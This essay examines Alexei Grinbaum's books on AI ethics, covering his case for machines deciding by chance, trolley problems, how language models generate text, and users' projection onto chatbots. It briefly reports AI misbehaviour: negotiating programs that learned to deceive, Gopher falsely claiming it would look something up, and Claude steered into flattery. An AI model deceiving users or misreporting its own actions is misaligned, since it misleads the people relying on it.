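# Alexei Grinbaum on AI, from "Les robots et le mal" (2019) to "Parole de machines" (2023)

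## Who is Alexei Grinbaum, and what are his two books about?

Alexei Grinbaum is a physicist and philosopher at CEA-Saclay, a research centre of the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) near Paris. He works on the foundations of quantum theory and the ethics of new technologies, and sits on the national committee that advises the French authorities on digital ethics. Two of his books are about artificial intelligence: *Les robots et le mal* ("Robots and Evil", 2019) and *Parole de machines* ("The Speech of Machines", 2023).

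In *Les robots et le mal* (2019), Grinbaum asks who is responsible when a computer system takes part in or causes a human conflict. He wants to keep machines from replacing people as moral agents, meaning beings whom others can praise or blame for their actions. To do this, he proposes building chance into the machine from the design stage. The summary in the French defence ministry's library catalogue opens with household robots that inform on people and chatbots that insult them, then turns to the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona on 18 March 2018.

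In *Parole de machines*, Grinbaum asks what happens to people, as citizens and as users of machines, once speech is no longer unique to them, and how the language and stories they have inherited can help them understand machines that talk. Both questions recur throughout the extracts that Bremme (2023) published under the book's title in *MédIAs Nouvelle génération*, an issue of the France Télévisions journal on media trends.

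### From quantum physics to ethics committees

According to the CEA, Alexei Grinbaum has two degrees in theoretical physics from St Petersburg State University, followed by a diploma in cognitive science and a doctorate from the École Polytechnique. His laboratory, LARSIM, is the philosophy of science group at Saclay. In a talk announcement, Université Grenoble Alpes (2020) described him as a specialist in quantum information who had been interested in the ethics of technology since 2003. Much of that early work concerned nanotechnology, and he coordinated the French side of a European nanotechnology observatory. The oldest entry on *Alexei Grinbaum*, his author page on the French journal platform Cairn.info, is a 2008 article about nanoscience.

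Grinbaum then worked on synthetic biology, robotics and AI, took part in a series of European research projects and served as an ethics expert to the European Commission, according to the biography published by the CCNE, France's ethics committee for the life sciences and health. He now coordinates AIOLIA, a European project on the ethics of AI in human cognition and behaviour, according to the notice for his lecture *Et le nombre s'est fait verbe* (2025). AI is one of several technologies he has studied, and the method he applies to it is not specific to computers.

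He also chairs the CEA's committee on digital ethics. Around the time of the 2019 book, he belonged to CERNA, a commission on the ethics of digital research, according to Sony CSL, a corporate research laboratory. He took on a more visible role at the CNPEN, the national pilot committee for digital ethics, which the prime minister launched in December 2019 and placed under the CCNE. He was a member by January 2020.

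The CNPEN issued nine opinions in a little over four years, on subjects including chatbots, automated vehicles, facial recognition and generative AI, according to CCNE du Numérique's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024). A decree of 23 May 2024 replaced the pilot with a permanent body, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN). The government took more than a year to fill it. The prime minister appointed Grinbaum, on the digital minister's proposal, in the Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2025).

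The permanent committee has twenty members besides its president, the computer scientist Claude Kirchner. They serve three-year terms, renewable once. According to CCNEN's press release on the appointments, *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025), they work unpaid and independently of whoever proposed them. The committee can take up a question on its own initiative or at the request of a public authority.

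The pilot committee's plenary assembly adopted its 2023 opinion on generative AI as a collective text. Such opinions are evidence of what the members could agree on, but only weak evidence of Grinbaum's own views.

### The texts, in order

His work on AI between 2017 and 2025 includes three journal articles, two lectures, a technical paper and the two books. Two CNPEN opinions are also relevant because they address the same topics and date from his time as a member.

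- 2017: "The responsibility of calculating beings", an article in the *Revue française d'éthique appliquée*, a journal of applied ethics.
- 19 June 2017: Grinbaum (2017), in *Délivrer l'ordinateur du mal* ("Delivering the Computer from Evil"), a lecture in Paris. He already argues there that a learning machine should sometimes draw lots, and tells the audience that he is writing a book to develop the point.
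- 2018: "Against transparency: The value of randomness in machine ethics", in the same journal. It summarises the position of the coming book.
- 2019: *Les robots et le mal*, 212 pages, from the Paris publisher Desclée de Brouwer. In Orange's *Randomness*, an interview that the telecoms company published before the book came out, it still had the title *Satanas Ex Machina*.
- 15 September 2021: the CNPEN's opinion no. 3, on conversational agents, the committee's term for chatbots.
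- September 2022: Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2022), in *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language*, propose a hidden mark in machine-written text, so that readers can still tell it from human writing.
- 2023: *Parole de machines*.
- 30 June 2023: opinion no. 7, CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), in reply to a request that the digital minister had sent in February.
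- September 2023: "Talking to machines", an article in the review *Études*.
- 16 December 2025: *Et le nombre s'est fait verbe* ("And the Number Became Word"), a lecture at the École normale supérieure in Paris. The title reworks a line from the Gospel of John.

Grinbaum moved from the philosophy of robots to the philosophy of language before ChatGPT existed. He and Adomaitis wrote their paper about two months before its release, and the abstract already describes large language models as "asemantic", meaning that they work on the form of words without access to the meaning. ChatGPT later gave him a mass audience for this worry.

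### One melody on two instruments

Much of the material in these texts comes from the Bible, the Talmud and ancient literature. Grinbaum explained why at the start of the 2017 lecture, using an analogy with music. People who have only ever listened to the piano may not know what to make of the violin, he said, and vice versa. But if they hear the same melody on both instruments, they can easily recognize the common motif, even though the two versions sound completely different. He wants people who think about technology to learn, in the same way, to recognize motifs that myths and machines share.

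A motif, in this sense, is a similarity in function between a myth and a technical system. To find one, Grinbaum sets aside the system's material content and the myth's characters and plot, then compares who does what to whom in each. The main example in the lecture is the informer (*délateur*), who reveals hidden information in a human conflict. Grinbaum finds that function both in the denouncers of ancient Rome and in computer systems that learn from data.

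Myths suit this procedure because, as he reads them, many of their figures are little more than functions. He argues that the angels and demons of the Bible are jobs rather than persons. *Ha-satan*, which carries a definite article in Hebrew, is the job of accuser. That probably explains the working title *Satanas Ex Machina*, because the accuser's function appears in a machine without anyone having to believe that the machine is wicked.

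Grinbaum warns that identifying science with myth would be "a very bad idea". Their contexts differ completely, so a careful listener is right to reject any easy claim of a common origin. He thinks studying them side by side can still be fruitful in philosophy and the human sciences.

Grinbaum goes back to old stories because he thinks the ethics of technology must stay in line with older moral thought. In the Orange interview he drew this conclusion from the example of Hans Jonas, the German philosopher of technology, who in Grinbaum's telling spent years looking for a new ethics to fit new technology and never found one. Grinbaum therefore looks for what the English text of the interview calls "fundamental motives", themes that return from generation to generation and that earlier thinkers have already worked through.

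This is a thin argument, since one philosopher's failure does not show that the search was hopeless. The method itself has a larger gap. Almost any two things share a function if they are described abstractly enough, and in the lecture Grinbaum offers no test for telling a revealing motif from a coincidence. A motif can draw attention to a question that engineers had overlooked, but it cannot settle the answer, because the differences he sets aside to find the motif may be the ones that matter morally. He points to one such difference himself, which is that people in the biblical story trust God by definition but may well not trust a machine that acts as an informer.

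Grinbaum kept using this method when his subject changed. In the 2023 extracts, he says that one of "our duties in the digital city" is to find motifs that connect what looks unprecedented with the language people have inherited.

### How a language model produces text

The machines in *Parole de machines* run on language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, and the CNPEN set out the main steps in its 2023 opinion.

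An algorithm first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. During training, the vectors of tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to move close together, so a short distance between two vectors corresponds to some similarity between the tokens. The linguist J. R. Firth expressed the underlying idea in 1957, when he wrote that you know a word by the company it keeps. Another mechanism, called attention, adjusts the weight of each token according to the tokens around it.

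GPT models then learn a single task, predicting the next token from the ones before it. They train mostly on text that people have written, and nobody has to label it because the text itself shows which token came next. To generate text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, selects one, adds it to the end of the text and starts again. This process can produce sentences that nobody has written before.

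A model with only this training can continue a text, but it may converse poorly. Developers therefore train it further on chosen examples and on human feedback. Annotators pick the outputs they prefer from several, and reinforcement learning makes outputs of that kind more likely. Developers have since extended reinforcement learning well beyond annotators' preferences, but the leading chatbots still write token by token.

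Chance enters when the model selects a token, and a setting called temperature fixes how much. The model first gives each token *i* a score *z*ᵢ. In the standard method, the probability of that token at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose that the text so far is "The jury found him" and that only three continuations are in play: "guilty" with a score of 2, "innocent" with 1 and "asleep" with 0. At temperature 1 the model will write "guilty" about 67 times in 100, "innocent" 24 times and "asleep" 9 times. At temperature 0.5 the share of "guilty" rises to 87. At temperature 2 it falls to 51, and "asleep" climbs to 19. A low temperature thus gives predictable text and a high one gives more varied text, which is why the same question can get different answers on different days. A chatbot ordinarily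 draws lots at every token, with odds that its training has set.

### What people could talk to in 2019, and after November 2022

Little of this had reached the general public when *Les robots et le mal* came out. Researchers had invented the transformer, the type of network that language models use, in 2017. GPT-2, one of the first such text generators, interested mainly specialists. Most people who talked to a machine talked to a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, and Bremme recalls that users had to turn themselves into robots for Siri to understand them.

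Chatbots that learned from the public had a bad reputation. Microsoft put one called Tay on Twitter in 2016. Within a day it began to imitate the racist and sexual abuse that users sent it, and the company switched it off. In the 2017 lecture, Grinbaum described a chatbot's words as words that someone had already said somewhere. This description fits many systems of that time but is a poor account of a model that composes its text token by token.

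In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone use the language model GPT-3.5 through a simple chat window. According to Bremme, it had 100 million users after two months. The CNPEN attributed the launch both to OpenAI's ambition and to a practical motive, since users' conversations would help improve the system. ChatGPT relied on the same next-token prediction as GPT-2, but at a much larger scale and with human feedback added. The bigger change was social, because anyone could now obtain pages of fluent text on almost any subject, and readers could no longer assume that a person had written them.

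Grinbaum compares this with a claim by the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote in the late 1950s that whatever people do, know or experience makes sense only to the extent that they can speak about it. He replies, in the extracts from *Parole de machines*, that this condition held for thousands of years but no longer does, because humans have lost their monopoly on the speech used in public debate.

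## Why did "Les robots et le mal" want machines to decide by chance?

Four years before his book on machines that talk, Grinbaum was writing about machines that get mixed up in human quarrels. A robot assistant breaks someone's arm, a car hits a pedestrian, a chatbot insults its user or gives bad advice. People then ask what part the machine played, and they judge it. Grinbaum wanted to take the machine out of that judgement, and he thought a draw of lots could do it. In the 2017 lecture, Grinbaum reasoned roughly like this:

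1. A learning machine finds correlations across many cases and uses them to give a verdict on one case.
2. The user takes the correlation for a hidden cause.
3. When the verdict bears on a human conflict, people judge the machine as a party to it, the way they judge an informer.
4. The machine knows the words "good" and "evil" but not good and evil, so it does not belong among the things people judge morally.
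5. Only a draw of lots is neither good nor bad, so a machine that sometimes draws lots escapes the judgement.

### The informer

The comparison with informers comes from the *Life of Apollonius of Tyana*, by the Greek writer Philostratus. Apollonius, a first-century holy man, is in a Roman prison waiting for the emperor to try him. He talks to the other prisoners and learns that informers have put them there for things they might do in the future.

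One of them was a man from Cilicia who inherited a large fortune late in life. The informers reasoned that his money would help him if he ever plotted against the emperor. Another had planted fruit trees and vines on a small island at the mouth of the river Achelous, in western Greece. The informers reasoned that people who hide on islands generally have some reason to hide, so he must have crimes on his conscience.

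Both accusations use an "if..., then..." to apply a generalisation about a class of people to one man. Grinbaum thinks a learning machine does the same. It has no malice and makes no moral choice. It produces an answer without a "why", and the user supplies the missing cause. Grinbaum calls this the "prison of correlations" and compares the user to Kafka's Josef K., who never learns why he is prosecuted.

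Grinbaum overstates his case when he says that statistics can provide no information about the man on the island. Suppose that 10% of people who live alone on islands are fugitives, against 1% of everyone else. Then the man is ten times as likely to be a fugitive as someone who lives elsewhere. But if the emperor locks up everyone like him, nine prisoners in ten will be innocent. The correlation is evidence, but not nearly enough to jail anyone. That is still a good objection to informers, but the natural remedy is to find out more about the man or demand stronger proof, and it is hard to see how dice would help him.

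Grinbaum says that a machine that passes information to someone in a conflict should add "a dose of chance" to the communication. He does not say whether chance would determine what the machine reveals, whom it exposes, or whether it sends any message at all.

The lecture's second argument about informers matters more for Grinbaum's later work. In John's Gospel, Jesus calls the devil a liar who speaks from his own resources. Grinbaum follows the anthropologist René Girard in treating the devil as a kind of bad imitation, and describes a being in whom truth and falsehood are not separate. He then turns to chatbots, which learn from human conversations, and translation programs, which learn from human translations. More than five years before ChatGPT came out, he said that such machines imitate people without having any criterion of truth.

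In 2017 he again proposed chance as the remedy, which would make the imitation explicitly "non-divine and non-omniscient". A visible element of chance might well stop a user from treating a chatbot as an oracle, but it would not make the chatbot's answers any truer.

### Joshua and Achan

Grinbaum takes his way out of the informer's role from chapter 7 of the Book of Joshua. The Israelites have just taken Jericho, where God has claimed all the conquered people's property and forbidden anyone to touch it on pain of death. They expect more easy victories because God has promised them the land, but the inhabitants of Ai, a small town nearby, drive them back. Joshua tears his clothes and lies face down before the Ark until evening. God tells him that someone has broken the ban, and that the people must find the culprit and burn him.

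Joshua would naturally ask who it was. The biblical text contains no such question, but the Talmud adds one, along with God's reply: "But am I an informer?" The passage is in Aramaic, yet the word for informer is the Latin *delator*, spelled in Hebrew letters. God tells Joshua to throw dice instead. In Grinbaum's reading, God refuses to get involved in a human judgement, and leaves it to people to follow a procedure and seek, "or rather create", the truth. (The English text of Orange's interview has "rather than create", which reverses the point.)

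The lot falls on a man called Achan, who protests by asking what would have happened if it had fallen on Joshua. Joshua begs him to confess and reminds him that a draw of lots will also divide the land among the tribes. If Achan discredits the lot to save himself, nobody can trust it to divide the land. He confesses at once. Grinbaum takes the story to be about trust in the procedure, which Achan comes to see as more important than his own life. One chapter of the 2019 book is titled "Never will a throw of die abolish trust", a play on Mallarmé's poem about dice and chance.

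The story of Achan does not fully support Grinbaum's argument. In the story, drawing lots identifies a guilty man. When a car chooses between two groups of pedestrians by chance, the draw assigns death to people who have done nothing wrong. The story shows how a judge can stay out of a verdict by handing it to a procedure, but not that the procedure is morally neutral, which Grinbaum asserts in the lecture more than he argues for.

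American law has sometimes treated chance as the worse option. Real Life's *Just Randomness?* cites a 1979 US Supreme Court ruling that police had no right to stop drivers at random, because such stops were unreasonable seizures. Police owe drivers a reason for pulling them over, and random selection does not count as one.

### One person or five

Grinbaum's main example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram is heading for five people but can switch to a track where it will kill one. In the version for self-driving cars, software has to pick the victims. Grinbaum says in the interview that this is a model. A real car has little time and poor data, and the model leaves out those limits to isolate the moral question of whether a programmer should write moral values into the machine. In the lecture, he calls chance the best answer and the only ethically acceptable one, which means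 rejecting two other answers.

One option is to let the people decide, for instance by referendum. The Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, already had visitors decide whom a car should spare. It had collected 39.61 million decisions across 233 countries and territories, according to *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines* (Dumouchel, 2019), which challenged the survey on philosophical grounds. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, who debated the problem with Grinbaum at the École normale supérieure, had presented it to newspaper readers in *Voiture autonome* (2017), where he asked whether it is better to sacrifice the passengers or the pedestrians in an unavoidable accident.

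Frédéric Serval, a data analysis manager at Lego who questioned Grinbaum for Orange, pointed out that the answers on the website vary widely. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) adds that majority preferences are not a reliable guide to what should be done, which is why constitutions protect minorities. It also criticizes the questions, since a bare choice between a doctor and a homeless person tempts people to run over the homeless person. Grinbaum objects more generally that, whatever voters chose, a programmer would have to write it down as a ranking of values that people refuse to rank. He calls that an impossible demand.

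The other answer is to choose a function and optimise it. The programmer scores each outcome and the car picks the best one, which seems logical because a machine can only calculate. Grinbaum objects that people also judge an action by consequences that are still uncertain when the car acts, so rules fixed in advance will never fully satisfy them. He adds that a conflict of values is more than a comparison such as "7 > 4", especially when lives are at stake.

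These objections to functions are fair, but they don't favour the coin, because the later consequences are just as uncertain after a toss. A car that minimises deaths kills one person, while a car that tosses a fair coin kills either one or five with equal probability, an average of (1 + 5) / 2 = 3 deaths. Grinbaum does not specify the odds in the lecture or the interview, so the table also includes a weighted draw that saves the five with a probability of 5/6.

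| Rule | Risk to the one | Risk to each of the five | Average deaths | Risk to someone equally likely to be any of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 100% | 0% | 1 | 17% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 3 | 50% |
| Weighted draw | 83% | 17% | 1.67 | 28% |

The coin treats the six people equally. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) accepts that randomness can be a source of fairness, if "fair" means that everyone deserves an equal chance. But the last column is a serious problem for the coin, because people who did not know where they would be standing would all be safer with the car that minimises deaths. The weighted draw is a compromise, but Grinbaum could hardly adopt it, because it requires the machine to count lives, which he wanted to avoid.

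Grinbaum answers that chance is meant to keep good and bad as purely human concepts and to prevent machines from becoming moral agents. It was never meant to save lives. He told Serval that technology does both good and harm, and that nobody can undo the harm. On this view, keeping the machine out of ethics means accepting the two extra deaths.

That is a large sacrifice, and it is not clear that it is necessary. A rule such as "hit as few people as possible" leaves morality with the people who wrote it, provided they put their names to it. It also avoids the ugliest rankings of people. According to CNPEN's *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021), the pilot committee's opinion on self-driving cars, a German ethics commission had already proposed that cars in such dilemmas make no distinction between persons. A programmer can refuse to rank a doctor above a homeless person and still have the car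 hit as few people as possible. Grinbaum's proposal looks much better when there is one person on each side, because tossing a coin then causes no extra deaths and any reason for preferring one victim would be a ranking of persons.

Pencolé, in *Véhicules autonomes et biais algorithmiques*, makes the broader criticism that the usual framing of self-driving cars reduces ethical reasoning to technical rationality. Grinbaum shares some of this unease about settling moral questions by calculation, but engineers would still have to program his remedy.

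### Does the chance have to be real?

Serval objected that computers ordinarily produce only pseudo-random numbers, which a formula generates from a starting value. The same program run from the same starting value ten days later, on a colleague's machine, will give the same sequence, so the choice still has a cause. Serge Abiteboul, a computer scientist and member of the French Academy of Sciences, had told Grinbaum that the solution could work only with fundamental, irreducible randomness, for instance from a quantum device.

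Grinbaum, a specialist in quantum information, replied that the quantum device was unnecessary because apparent randomness is enough. The ethical argument depends on users thinking the choice is random. He gave the example of programs with undefined behaviour. The description of the compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) does not specify some of their results, so those results look random even to the programmer.

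This deals with the technical objection, since the argument was always about how people judge the machine. But if only belief matters, a manufacturer could hide a ranking of victims behind a fake draw, and the machine would escape judgement just as well. Serval came close to this objection when he asked whether people should relate to machines as the Jews did to the God of the Talmud, when the machines only pretend to do what they cannot do. Grinbaum answered that he preferred the word "trust" to "faith". The change of word does not help much, because a user who trusts a fake draw has still been fooled.

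He conceded more on the objection that people find lotteries unfair. He raised it himself, citing APB and Parcoursup, the French platforms that allocate places in higher education. He said that people find it unacceptable for a random draw to decide, although he thought this was slowly changing.

People are not always so hostile to chance when they make the choice themselves. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), researchers asked participants who should get a kidney and let them flip a coin instead of deciding. Some did, perhaps because they thought it was fair. The researchers' models also suggest that people use random methods largely to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps to avoid personal responsibility. That is awkward for Grinbaum, because the same motive could lead a car maker to program its cars to choose at random.

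### Who is responsible?

MIAI Grenoble Alpes' *Conférence « Les robots et le mal » d’Alexei Grinbaum*, the announcement of a talk in January 2020, describes the death of a woman hit by an Uber car in Arizona as the first pedestrian death caused by an algorithm, and asks who is responsible. It answers that making AI benevolent is not the point, and that only chance can free the machine from the responsibility people want to place on it.

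The Uber death is an odd example to use in arguing for chance. Choosing by chance makes sense only when at least two options each have something in their favour, and stopping for a pedestrian is better than hitting her. The CNPEN describes a similar problem in what it calls the first fatal accident with a car in automated mode, in May 2016. A Tesla drove into a white lorry because its sensors had not distinguished the trailer from the pale sky. Accidents like that raise questions about who tested the sensors and who allowed the car on the road, and choosing by chance doesn't help answer them.

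In cases where a draw does make sense, responsibility seems to return to the designer. New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* contrasts a human driver who swerves in panic, whom others may forgive, with a car programmed to make the same move, which looks more like premeditated injury. Replacing the rule with a coin toss doesn't remove the premeditation, because someone decided to use the coin, which options to include and what odds to give them. If the choice is between killing one person and killing five, whoever chose even odds accepted two more deaths on average than if the car always spared the five. Serval had said that people always define the function a machine optimises, and Grinbaum agreed; this applies equally to a draw.

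He could accept all this, because his aim was to clear the machine of blame, not its maker. But at the end of the lecture he also wants computer scientists to say loudly that engineers do not necessarily control what they have created, and that it is good to leave some chance in the machine. A manufacturer's lawyer could quote this in the company's defence. If the machine cannot be judged and its maker is not in control, the victim's family may have nobody to hold to account.

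According to the talk announcement, Grinbaum considered the ability to take AI out of human judgement, "by reducing transparency in favor of opacity", an essential value in machine ethics. This contradicts most advice on AI. His reason was that people are not transparent when they make moral choices. He told Serval that he did not know whether justice was more important than freedom, and that he decided by context, by instinct and within his limited resources. A predetermined function, by contrast, is transparent by definition and reveals a ranking of values.

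The informer argument suggests why "Les robots et le mal" would add opacity to machines whose decisions, as the same announcement puts it, are already "fundamentally non-interpretable". Users suspect a hidden reason when a neural network gives an answer that nobody can explain, but if they believe the machine has drawn lots, they know there is no hidden reason to find.

Other philosophers have defended opaque machines on the more modest ground that people are opaque too. According to Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argue that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, so the demand for more transparency is mistaken. Hill rejects this argument. One relevant difference is that people can ask a human driver for reasons, doubt them, and punish the driver for a bad choice.

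Grinbaum's own story of Joshua also counts against him. Joshua could appeal to trust in the lot because everyone knew that lots were being drawn and what the draw would settle. People can trust a draw whose result is unpredictable, but only if the procedure is public, so an opaque design does harm that an unpredictable result does not.

The CNPEN took up random choice in its 2021 opinion. ActuIA lists Grinbaum among the members of the working group, but the opinion is a collective text, which the members present adopted unanimously. It holds that a car is not a moral agent even when its designers have fixed its behaviour in advance, and it blames phrases such as "decision to kill" for projecting morality onto the vehicle. On that view, better language could do part of the work that Grinbaum gave to chance. Random choice appears as one of five options, which can be combined:

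- banning the cars from certain areas;
- giving them separate lanes;
- choosing at random, to break the causal chains that lead to harm and shield the car from moral projections;
- writing explicit rules into law;
- not treating dilemmas as a special case in the software at all.

In the same opinion, the CNPEN asks regulators to require transparent design, in a form suited to users and to the authorities that certify the cars.

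## What does "Parole de machines" say is happening when a machine talks?

In *Parole de machines*, Grinbaum turns from machines' decisions to their speech. He argues that a language model calculates its sentences without understanding them, and that readers project meaning onto those sentences and are really affected by it. He argues this in four pages of extracts, published under his name, that Bremme chose for her magazine in 2023. She introduced the book as "philosophy and poetry".

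### Sentences made from numbers

Grinbaum rejects the idea that a chatbot is a parrot. He writes that the machine builds its sentences out of numbers, in a way radically different from a human's, instead of copying and pasting them. This improves on his 2017 lecture, where he had described a chatbot's words as ones that someone had already said. But he also denies that the calculation contains any logical or conceptual reasoning. Where a reader may notice an allusion, he says, the machine has only found a numerical correlation. He and Adomaitis had called models "asemantic" for the same reason.

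The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar point in the same magazine to explain why chatbots get things wrong. He said GPT models how words relate to one another, not how language might relate to the perceived world, so it has no intention of creating disinformation and no ability to avoid it. Grinbaum is more interested in the reader, who senses a "digital individual" behind the text even though nobody is there. He argues that if the effect on the user is real, the projection is just as real for that user, in the mode of "as if".

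Grinbaum describes the user as affectionate, irritable and often bored, a "worshipper of useful functions". The same person is also the citizen whom the Enlightenment expected to be rational and informed. Users also learn from the machine, often without noticing, and then treat other people as it has treated them. Grinbaum's example is the filters that developers add to block insults and dangerous advice, because a model does not master the meaning of words. He thinks their overall effect is good, but they also produce sterile conversations, and he fears that people will start to talk that way themselves. His fear is plausible, though he offers no measurements to support it.

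Grinbaum mostly treats unplanned behaviour as creativity. Generative systems were soon writing press articles and designing magazine covers, although people had long expected AI to take over routine tasks and leave creative work alone. Nobody had explicitly programmed this ability, which he calls "emergent". In their 2022 paper, Grinbaum and Adomaitis gave a less welcome example, in which two programs learning to negotiate in ordinary language also learned to deceive their opponents, although nobody had designed them to.

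Emergence poses a problem for the claim about meaning. In Nota's *Le robot qui valait un milliard de singes* (2023), François Fleuret, a machine learning professor in Geneva, describes ChatGPT as a gifted statistical imitator but also credits it with abilities far beyond what it was taught. If training on the next token can produce abilities that nobody planned, then we can't infer everything the model can do from the training method. Grinbaum accepts this for creativity, but he needs a further argument to rule out that meaning could emerge in the same way.

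### Why it does not help to know that it is a machine

Projection means attributing human traits such as knowledge, feeling or intention to a machine. Grinbaum and Adomaitis illustrate it with Gopher, a language model from 2021. When a user asked about the history of Prague Castle, Gopher replied that it was not sure it had learned this and offered to look it up. The user said yes, and Gopher simply answered, naming two kings who had expanded the castle.

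The chatbot had not looked anything up. It also wrongly named Ferdinand V as a sixteenth-century king; the Ferdinand who ruled Bohemia then was Ferdinand I. A user who believed it had searched had an extra reason to trust the mistake. Many chatbots can now search the web, so the same offer may be true today, but the user can't tell without knowing what the model is connected to.

The other example is a chatbot that ran on GPT-3 and had learned from a dead woman's conversations to imitate her emotional responses. Her partner, Joshua, asked whether it was really her. When the chatbot, "Jessica", answered that of course it was and asked how he could even question it, he replied, "You died."

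Joshua knew he was talking to a machine, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that the conversations still affected him deeply. They suggest that an emotional response happens so quickly that the user's knowledge is briefly suspended, and projection follows. They cite a 1978 psychology article about projection as a defence mechanism, which is weak support for a claim about chatbots. Their explanation might cover a momentary lapse, but Joshua had not forgotten anything, since he said in the middle of the conversation that Jessica was dead.

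The "as if" of the 2023 book fits him better. A reader can cry over a character in a novel without believing that the character ever lived. If projection works like that, a label saying "this is a machine" will correct a false belief but may not change the feeling, which never depended on that belief.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) go further in *Beyond Turing*. They argue that a machine no longer has to pass for a person in conversation, as Alan Turing's test requires, to affect people psychologically, emotionally or morally. For them, the ethical question is whether those effects are equivalent to the effects of talking to a human. Researchers could study that by experiment, without first settling what the machine understands. The 2022 paper also grants that projection is not always harmful, since treating a chatbot as if it knew things can help people get useful information from it.

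Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, question the distinction between appearance and reality that much of this debate relies on. Grinbaum partly agrees. He says that projections are real for the user, but he also calls them "only" projections, which implies that genuine meaning exists somewhere else. This implication needs some defence, because readers have to interpret human writing too.

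### The golem and the number

Grinbaum and Adomaitis use a medieval legend to illustrate the confusion between people and machines. The prophet Jeremiah makes a perfect golem, an artificial man, and it can speak. The golem warns him that when people meet in the street, they will no longer know whether God or Jeremiah made the person in front of them. When Jeremiah asks what he should do, the golem tells him to undo it.

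They take from this legend an ethical rule against blurring the line between humans and machines. They add that a language model might also advise people to shut it down, and that people might wrongly think the advice is meaningful. But the legend works only because the golem's advice is meaningful. The golem understands the problem better than the prophet does. So the story supports their worry about confusing machines with humans, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that talking machines do not know what they are saying.

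Grinbaum's other main image is the number that becomes word. In the extracts, he describes the machines' language as a projection of number onto something that only looks like culture. He compares this language to the water that covers the temples of Alexandria and the streets of Venice, and fears that it will swallow human joys and pains. He used the image as the title of a talk at the Collège des Bernardins in Paris, *Et le nombre s'est fait verbe. La parole des machines* (Grinbaum, 2023), and again for his lecture at the École normale supérieure in December 2025. The lecture's questions, according to the school's notice, were whether people should trust an AI system and whether talking machines are changing their relationship to language and to the human condition. The notice doesn't give his answers.

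### Do models represent what they talk about?

Thibaut Giraud, who makes philosophy videos on YouTube as "Monsieur Phi", opens *La Parole aux machines* (2025) by claiming, as Grinbaum already had, that humans have lost their monopoly on language. He also agrees that chatbots are not parrots. But his account departs from Grinbaum's, as Anselin explained in *Robots parleurs*, a May 2026 review for *La Vie des idées*. Giraud thinks models build internal representations, meaning stable patterns of activity that correspond to things in the world or to aspects of a task.

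Grinbaum's best example is a model that researchers trained on written records of chess games. Some of its artificial neurons became more or less active depending on whether a piece stood on a particular square. He says that this alone would be a correlation. But the researchers then changed those neurons' values as if the piece had gone, and the model's next moves changed to match. So the model was using these neurons' activity to choose its moves. Training on lists of moves alone had produced something in the model that works like a chessboard.

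This is good evidence against the idea that a model handles only the form of words. Chess is a favourable case, though, because a list of moves fully determines the position, while no list of sentences fully determines grief or guilt. Giraud's other example is closer to ordinary language. The AI company Anthropic found patterns in its model Claude linked to particular themes and behaviours. By adjusting some of them, researchers could make Claude flatter the user or bring up the Golden Gate Bridge compulsively. The bridge pattern clearly affects what Claude says, but it could represent a topic in texts without giving Claude any contact with the bridge beyond those texts.

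Researchers can also project, reading more into a pattern than is there. The best protection is an intervention like the one used on the chess model, which tests whether changing the pattern changes the behaviour in the expected way.

Giraud argues as a functionalist that something is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, whatever material it is made of. He therefore has to answer John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book to answer Chinese messages, so well that people outside think someone inside understands them. Searle concluded that a machine could talk without understanding. Giraud replies that Searle is looking at only one component, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, room and rules.

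The same reply works against Grinbaum's argument from numbers. He concludes that the machine has no access to meaning because he finds only correlations in its calculations. But someone who looked at single brain cells would not find meaning there either, so what a system is made of does not settle the matter. Giraud still has to show that a model has the right organisation, and Anselin doubts some of the claims Giraud bases on this argument. Giraud calls models simulators rather than agents, yet also says that they have some autonomy in their values. Anselin also regrets that Giraud does not discuss the view that thinking depends on having a living body. Anselin argues that if speaking requires an intention, lived experience and a place in social life, it is much less clear that humans have lost their monopoly on it.

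Mathematics is a harder test for Grinbaum's view, because he denied that the machine's calculations contain logical reasoning. If a model proved an unproved conjecture about waves, it would have no earlier proof to copy. If it also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, the result would be a chain of valid reasoning by the ordinary standards of mathematics.

A Lean check does not show that a model understands its proof, since Lean can verify a proof about waves without any understanding of waves. Finding the proof is better evidence, because the model has to pick useful steps out of an enormous number that are valid but lead nowhere. This suggests that it tracks how mathematical ideas relate to one another, and those relations are a large part of what a mathematical term means. The meaning of "I'm sorry" also depends on whether the speaker regrets anything,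 and a proof is no evidence of regret. The chess model already shows that "asemantic" is too strong a description of what models compute, but Grinbaum can still say that nobody means it when a chatbot apologises.

### Does chance keep a chatbot from being judged?

Chatbots also offer a test of Grinbaum's 2019 remedy, which was to have machines decide by chance so that nobody would treat them as moral agents. This comparison is an inference, and Grinbaum does not make it in the extracts. A chatbot usually chooses every token partly by chance, yet people still credit and blame it. In 2022 a Google engineer said that the company's chatbot system LaMDA was "sentient". Even Bremme, who tells her readers to stop humanising AI, writes a few paragraphs later that ChatGPT doesn't give a damn about truth or falsehood.

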